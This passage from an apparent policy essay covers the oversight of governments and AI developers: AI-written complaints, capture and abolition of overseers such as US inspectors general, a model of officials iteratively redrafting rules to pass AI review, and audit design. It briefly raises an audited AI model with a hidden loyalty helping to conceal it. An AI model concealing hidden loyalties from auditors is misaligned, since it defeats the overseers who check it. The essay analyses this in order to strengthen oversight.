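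Some checks need no AI. A short program can recalculate every payment an agency has made, and it won't share a language model's blind spots. But it checks only what its author thought of, so a program that repeated the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme would have confirmed the unlawful debts.

These options may not be enough if a few people have exclusive access to a far stronger model. Companies could share that model with auditors, as Forethought proposes. But an auditor who used a company's model to examine itself would get a 0 for shared components, and a model with a hidden loyalty might help conceal it. Auditors would need to combine the company's model with other models and with checks that don't rely on AI.

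### Complaints and comments written by AI

New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, warned in October 2026 that AI-written requests and complaints were straining the country's whole official information system. Central government agencies, excluding the police and defence, had completed over 87,000 requests in the previous financial year, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026). Allen did not say how many of these AI had written, so it is hard to tell how much AI adds to the workload.

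Some of the extra complaints are welcome. A chatbot can help people realise that a decision was wrong, and can draft a complaint for someone who struggles to write one, which makes an ombudsman more likely to hear about a faulty system. Chatbots also direct people to the European Ombudsman's office, but many who complain there should have gone to another body. The office referred 2,008 complainants or complaints elsewhere in 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that the office set up an AI taskforce partly to reduce complaints outside its remit.

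AI-written complaints can also take longer to handle. Allen says they can dwell on minor details and include false information. The Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland (2026) has received submissions that cite foreign cases or laws that don't exist, and somebody has to look these up. Suppose an office has 20 investigators who each close 100 complaints a year. If the number of complaints doubles to 4,000 and each takes 25% longer, the office needs 50 investigators.

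Overseers can also infer less from a long complaint than they used to. Eight careful pages once took the kind of effort that, as Bawn notes, makes a complaint believable, but a chatbot can now produce them in a minute. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) advises agencies not to worry about AI if they can understand the problem. If they can't, it advises them to phone or write to the person and ask for an explanation in the person's own words. The office has added the same request to the top of its complaint form.

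Public consultations are easier to flood, because people can comment without having a case of their own. In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used automated software to submit 7.7 million of them. Repeated wording helped to expose many of the fake comments, but a language model can word each one differently.

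Agencies can limit the damage from mass comment campaigns by counting distinct arguments instead of comments, since repeating an objection adds no new argument. AI can sort the comments, but it may group an unusual comment with common ones and hide, for example, a scientist's report of an error in the agency's data. To learn how many people hold a view, an agency would do better to survey a random sample, because a campaign can't add people to a sample the agency draws itself.

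## How checks are captured, worked around or abolished

An overseer with enough staff and good software can still lose its independence or access, or be abolished. Capture rarely requires bribery, because the institution may control the overseer's budget, choose its leaders or hire its former staff. A government can also close an overseer that stays honest despite this pressure.

### Jobs on the other side

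People who check an institution may hope to work there, particularly if it pays more. Darleen Druyun negotiated contracts with Boeing for the US Air Force while she was arranging to join the company, which had already hired her daughter. She later admitted agreeing to an inflated price for a fleet of tanker aircraft as a parting gift to Boeing. In 2004 a court sentenced her to nine months in prison.

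Most cases are harder to prove, because an overseer can be lenient without making a deal with anyone. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and an AI developer would pay her $600,000. If a lenient report raises her chance of a job offer by ten percentage points, and she would stay for three years, the report is worth an expected 0.1 × 3 × $400,000 = $120,000 in extra pay to her.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which Brundage and colleagues want for AI auditors. But if the evaluator expects half of such offers to lapse while she waits, the gentle report is still worth $60,000 to her. A cooling-off period for Druyun also wouldn't have covered her daughter. Higher pay for evaluators would help more, but few public bodies can come close to what developers offer.

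### Locked doors

Members of the US Congress have a legal right to visit immigration detention centres unannounced. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began requiring a week's notice, which is long enough to clean a building or move people out of it. A court blocked the requirement, but Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, secretly reinstated it in early 2026. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Court Again Orders Trump-Vance Administration to Restore Congressional Oversight of ICE Detention*, a statement from the plaintiffs' side, says her memo became known only after officials in Minnesota turned away members carrying a court order.

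In February the court ordered the department to restore access, and it later extended the order to every member of Congress. The government appealed. In July the judge paused the lawsuit until the appeal is over, according to Law360's *Judge Stays ICE Oversight Visit Case Pending Appeal*.

Even an overseer with a clear right of entry can spend months in court while the institution refuses access. For companies, the law could attach an automatic penalty to refusal. For example, a developer that shut out its auditor might have to delay its next model until it let the auditor back in, which would give the developer a reason to want a quick ruling. Such a penalty is harder to design for a government department, because another part of the same government would have to impose it.

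### The inspectors general

Most large US departments have an inspector general, an independent auditor who works inside the department and reports to both its head and Congress. Congress created the posts in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email. They included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The two-sentence emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason.

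The law required more than that. In 2022, in response to earlier dismissals by Trump, Congress required presidents to give it notice and a reason (The Washington Times, 2025). The notice must be given 30 days ahead, and the reason must be specific to the person.

Eight of the inspectors general Trump had dismissed sued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that Judge Ana Reyes refused them emergency relief in February 2025, then ruled in September that Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could give the required 30 days' notice and dismiss them again. He had already nominated successors for four of the eight posts, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, at the Department of Labor.

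Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the president's power to dismiss officials. The case resumed in July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare their requests for a final judgment. The inspectors general may still receive back pay, but that would not help the audits. The rule gave Congress a month to object to a dismissal but no new way to stop one.

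It has since become harder to write stronger protection into law. In *Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to affect dozens of other commissions. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. It did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower officials whom department heads appoint.

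According to the same analysis, Congress could still require the Senate's consent for more posts, or a minimum number of members present before a commission acts. It could also require more than a bare majority for decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party had to agree. These rules make it harder for a president to use a commission as a weapon. They do little to stop a president who wants the commission to do nothing, because dismissing enough members would leave it unable to act.

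Ordinary staff may be safer than their leaders. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled for Maurene Comey, a prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed by email. His opinion, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), explains that civil service law allows such dismissals only for a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to reply. The government argued that the Constitution overrode these limits. According to *Judge* (Wagner, 2026), Furman thought that accepting this argument would upset the country's constitutional balance. If the ruling stands, it protects an auditor from dismissal for an awkward finding, but it protects her much less if the government abolishes her office.

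### Homeland Security's oversight offices

Congress had set up three offices to check the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law. One investigated civil rights complaints, one helped people with visa and work permit problems, and the detention ombudsman dealt with abuse in detention centres. The civil rights office handled complaints about facial recognition at airports, according to Democracy Forward's *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security’s Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*.

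On 21 March 2025 the department told more than 300 employees of these offices that it was abolishing their jobs. A spokesperson called the offices "internal adversaries". The department later argued in court that it had only refocused them on the work the law required. Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for the three non-profit groups that sued, replies that the department had asked for permission to cut every post two weeks before announcing the cuts, and that the department, which employs 200,000 people, made no such layoffs elsewhere.

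The case also went to Judge Reyes. On 23 May she declined to stop the layoffs, which took effect that day, but ordered the department to state publicly that the offices were still open. The department said it would not abolish them after all. In July she rejected the groups' request for an injunction as moot, meaning that events had made it irrelevant, and in March 2026 she refused to reconsider. The groups had asked in January for a final ruling that the closures were illegal, but Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin* does not record one.

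The three offices that survived were tiny. The department's staffing plans, given in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, add up to between 35 and 39 people. The new staff also had to learn the work, because the department had dismissed "hundreds of experienced employees" (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, *Denouncing Into the Void*, 2026).

#### Control of the money

A week after promising to keep the offices open, the department sent Congress a budget proposal that would have ended funding for the detention ombudsman and cut the other two offices by 90%, according to Public Citizen's brief. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the ombudsman's staff fell from more than 100 at the start of 2025 to five a year later.

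In May 2026 the department closed the ombudsman's office and said that Congress had done it by passing the department's budget. Kanishka Singh of Reuters reported that the budget law did not require the closure. A court order and a statute had kept the office in existence for a year, but it did not have enough staff to visit the detention centres.

The usual remedy is to stop the institution from controlling its overseer's funding, as Britain does by funding its Financial Ombudsman Service through a levy. A legislature can also fix an overseer's budget for several years at a time. But the Department of Homeland Security emptied its oversight offices even though Congress had funded them, so an overseer also needs the power to hire its own staff. It also needs leaders whom the institution does not choose, a safeguard that Amsterdam's new advisory council lacks because the city's executive chooses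 its leaders.

### A government that keeps the checks and learns to pass them

Closing an oversight office attracts lawsuits and headlines, but *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes a less visible danger. A democratic government introduces AI into its agencies and, in good faith, builds procedures to check that the decisions are lawful. It then loses power to a government with autocratic aims, which inherits both the AI and the checks.

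An AI model's output is uncertain, so an agency can't defend it in court without fixed criteria, cut-off scores and written reasons. A proposed action either passes the review or gets a flag, and Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface". A stable boundary helps outsiders spot violations, but it also helps insiders learn exactly what will pass.

Suppose the new government wants to investigate charities that oppose it. Officials draft a rule that targets charities which criticise ministers, and the review flags it. The second draft targets charities that spend over 20% of their income on campaigning, and the review flags that too. The third targets charities that file accounts late and receive foreign donations. It passes, although it still covers most of the government's critics. In an older agency, many officials would also have had to go along with the plan.

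#### The model

In Peterson's model, failure means that overseers and courts can no longer reliably stop or reverse what the government does, even if elections continue. F is the probability of failure once an autocratic government has taken office:

F = 1 − (1 − F0) · exp(−m)

m = m0 + h · x · s

F0 is the chance that open abuse, such as ignoring a court order, succeeds, and exp(−m) is the chance that quiet abuse fails. Democracy survives only if both fail. x is the share of official decisions that go through AI review, and s is how standardised the review is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. h measures how easily insiders can exploit the system, and m0 covers quiet abuse that would be possible without the system.

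The following numbers are invented. Let x = 0.8, h = 0.5 and m0 = 0, and suppose a reform raises standardisation from 0.5 to 1:

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation (s) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that open abuse succeeds (F0) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the quiet route succeeds (1 − exp(−m)) | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Chance of failure (F) | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The reform cuts open abuse by a third but leaves democracy slightly less safe. The result depends on how widely the agency uses the system. If only 40% of decisions went through it, the reform would instead reduce the chance of failure from 0.37 to 0.35. Peterson expects early rounds of standardisation to help, because they expose blatant violations, and later rounds to do less good and more harm.

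The danger may also outlast whatever prompted the reform. A government that automates quickly during a budget crisis will probably not reverse all the changes afterwards, because services depend on the new system and rebuilding it is expensive. Peterson therefore expects later democratic governments to make only partial repairs, which may leave the system more standardised than is safe.

#### Three safeguards

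Peterson's proposals all make it harder to learn by trial and error. To use invented numbers again, if each draft has a 1% chance of passing the review and then lasting long enough to do damage, a government that can test 100 drafts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100).

Separation of duties limits how many drafts political leaders can submit on their own. If each draft had a 1% chance of success and they could test only ten, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to about 10%. An agency can also keep review apart from operations, so that the people who want a rule don't see detailed scores that tell them how to rewrite it, and each new draft is closer to a guess. With fast remedy, courts or other bodies can reverse a harmful decision before it has much effect. If that halved the chance of success per draft to 0.5%, at least one of 100 drafts would succeed about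 39% of the time.

Peterson treats record-keeping separately from standardisation, and in that analysis better records for outsiders only reduce the risk. By this reasoning, the dossiers that Caputo wants agencies to keep on their AI systems would do little harm, as long as they did not also show ministers how to get past the review.

#### What the model assumes

Peterson offers no data, only a model of how the danger could arise. Nobody knows the real values of h or F0 for any agency, or whether any government has passed the point where more standardisation does harm. The model predicts that after a change of government, decisions that pass every procedure but cause public controversy should be more common where AI review is widespread and standardised. Researchers could test this, particularly if they could see how often officials revised each draft.

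The conclusion also depends on clearer rules leaving plenty of grey area to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that the effect would weaken or disappear if standardisation settled enough of the disputed cases. The effect should also be weaker where AI only advises officials. On the other hand, the basic model treats each part of the administration as a separate target, but agencies often share software, so a trick that worked in one could work in all of them.

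Ministers have long sent drafts back to government lawyers until they got one they could accept. AI review would make this much faster and involve fewer people who might object. But a government that can dismiss 17 inspectors general in an evening may not bother with repeated reviews.

### When the overseer gains too much power

A body that can inspect and stop the most capable AI systems is itself powerful, so strong checks carry their own danger. Critics also worry that compulsory audits will protect big companies from competition. A $1 million audit would cost 2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that brings in $10 billion.

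The federal FRONTIER Act would largely avoid this problem, since it covers only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Even for the smallest of them, a $1 million audit would add about 0.3% to yearly AI spending. The objection is stronger against laws that cover small firms and against standards that big companies help to write. For instance, a rule requiring a safety team of 50 would cost nothing extra for an established developer that already had one.

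#### Leverage over developers

Governments could use safety powers to punish or pressure developers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how this might happen, although it did not involve an audit. Rita Lin, the California judge who struck down one of the two supply chain designations, wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", Law & Crime reports. She also found that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing before the designation. But the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so developers can't rely on judges to agree.

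The power to suspend a model would give an official more leverage than the power to decide whether to buy it, because a suspension would affect every customer. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection because it relies on a verifier's report before a suspension. But the government would license the verifiers, and a verifier that wanted to keep its licence might report the risk that officials expected it to find.

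Supervision also gives supervisors knowledge and access. Evaluators who work inside a developer, as California's ASSURE Act proposes, might learn about dangerous abilities and unfixed security flaws before anyone else. A president who feared that a company would help a rival seize power might put loyalists in charge of supervising it. Even if the president sincerely saw this as a precaution, it would give one faction privileged access to the strongest AI.

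#### Several overseers

Overseers could misuse their knowledge of a model and their access to it. This is a reason to limit their powers, but a much weaker reason to have no overseers, since an unsupervised developer has the same knowledge and access. Overseers can be allowed to test a model but not to copy it or use it for other work, and the developer can log every test. The law can list the grounds on which anyone may suspend a model and let a court review the order within days.

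Splitting the job between several overseers, each appointed by a different body, would also help. Suppose each of three overseers has a 30% chance of being captured. If a president appoints all three, they will probably be captured together, so the chance that nobody speaks up is close to 30%. If the legislature, the courts and the president appoint one each, and the overseers' failures are independent, that chance falls to 0.3³, or about 3%.

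Having more overseers also means more people who could abuse the job. If each of three overseers has a 10% chance of trying to stop a model for political reasons, and any one of them can do so, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If two have to agree, it falls to about 3%. But the two-vote rule also lets two captured overseers block a justified stop. If each has a 30% chance of being captured, two or more would be captured 22% of the time. It therefore makes sense to let any single overseer investigate and publish, but to require two to order a stop.

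*Slaughter* makes this arrangement difficult at the US federal level. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court regards enforcing the law against private parties as executive power, which the president must control. Congress has an independent auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. But the Court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official it can remove. An overseer that answered to Congress could therefore only report, and a federal overseer with the power to order a developer to stop would probably have to answer to the president. State regulators are outside the president's control, but the FRONTIER Act would take away their power to require audits for catastrophic risk.
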